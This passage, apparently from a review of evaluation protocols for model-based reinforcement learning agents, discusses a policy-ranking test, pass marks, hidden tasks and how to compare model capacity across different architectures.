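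| Topic on the card | What the protocol covers | Possible addition |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution shift | Only the shift that results from the agent's own learning | Test the trained policy with one changed physical property |
| Effects of alternative actions | Nothing | Return the simulator to one state, try several actions and compare the results with the model's predictions |
| Accuracy of rewards and outcomes | The return gap, which combines errors in rewards and next states | Record reward errors separately |
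| Agreement on policy ranking | A few reference policies | Rank at least ten saved policies in both the model and the environment |
| Reliability of uncertainty estimates | Nothing | Compare predicted uncertainty with actual error in the states the policy visits |

None of these additions requires more training runs. The uncertainty check is especially useful for narrow models, whose errors an ensemble can miss.

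Yu and colleagues suggest four groups of policies for the ranking test: those that collected the training data, fixed policies of varying strength, policies that reach less familiar states, and policies optimised in the model. Ten policies form 45 pairs, so a model that orders 40 pairs correctly has a ranking accuracy of 89%. It also matters which five pairs are wrong, because reversing two strong policies is more likely to mislead an optimiser than reversing two weak ones.

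The card has no question about model capacity, irrelevant features, tuning or a true-dynamics control. Researchers could therefore answer all twelve questions without establishing why their agent failed.

### Objections to a common protocol

A single robustness score would hide trade-offs. Suppose one agent keeps 90% of its return with narrow models and 50% with distractors, and another does the reverse. Their averages are equal, but the first is the better choice for a robot with little computing power and the second for a robot with many irrelevant sensors. Yu and colleagues recommend publishing the full set of scores. If a leaderboard needs one number, they suggest setting it to zero whenever a model fails an essential test, so that good results on other tests cannot offset the failure.

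However, pass marks create sharp cut-offs. In Yu and colleagues' example for robots that handle objects on a table, a model needs a ranking accuracy of at least 75%. If two models score 0.8 on every component of the final score and pass the other tests, one with 76% ranking accuracy gets 0.8 overall and one with 74% gets zero. With only 45 pairs of policies, this difference in ranking accuracy could easily be due to chance. Yu and colleagues describe their pass marks as illustrative and recommend setting them before testing, which would prevent anyone from choosing them to favour a particular model.

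Researchers may also tune their agents to the published disturbances. For example, if no distractor responds to the agent's actions, an agent could do well by ignoring every feature it cannot control. That agent would fail at a task like Reacher-easy, where its actions do not affect the goal it has to reach. This shortcut would be less useful if the protocol included distractors that respond to actions and at least one task with an important feature that does not.

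Yu and colleagues also recommend keeping some tasks secret until the final evaluation. Someone independent then has to train each agent on them. One hidden task with all 12 conditions and ten seeds would need 120 runs per agent, a fifth as many as the main test, but the results would provide little evidence of how agents perform on other unfamiliar tasks.

Comparing capacity across different architectures is the hardest problem. A thousand parameters in a network that remembers earlier observations do not provide the same capacity as a thousand in one that receives only the current state. The experimenter can find the smallest sufficient model for each architecture, always using ordinary maximum-likelihood training, and then shrink each one by the same proportions to measure how quickly performance falls.

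This method does not show which architecture uses its capacity best. An architecture that needs a million parameters could lose return more slowly than one that needs 10,000, but be a poor choice for a small device. The results should include the parameter count and computing time for each smallest sufficient model. Even with these figures, the capacity test gives stronger evidence when comparing two training methods on the same network than when comparing two different networks.
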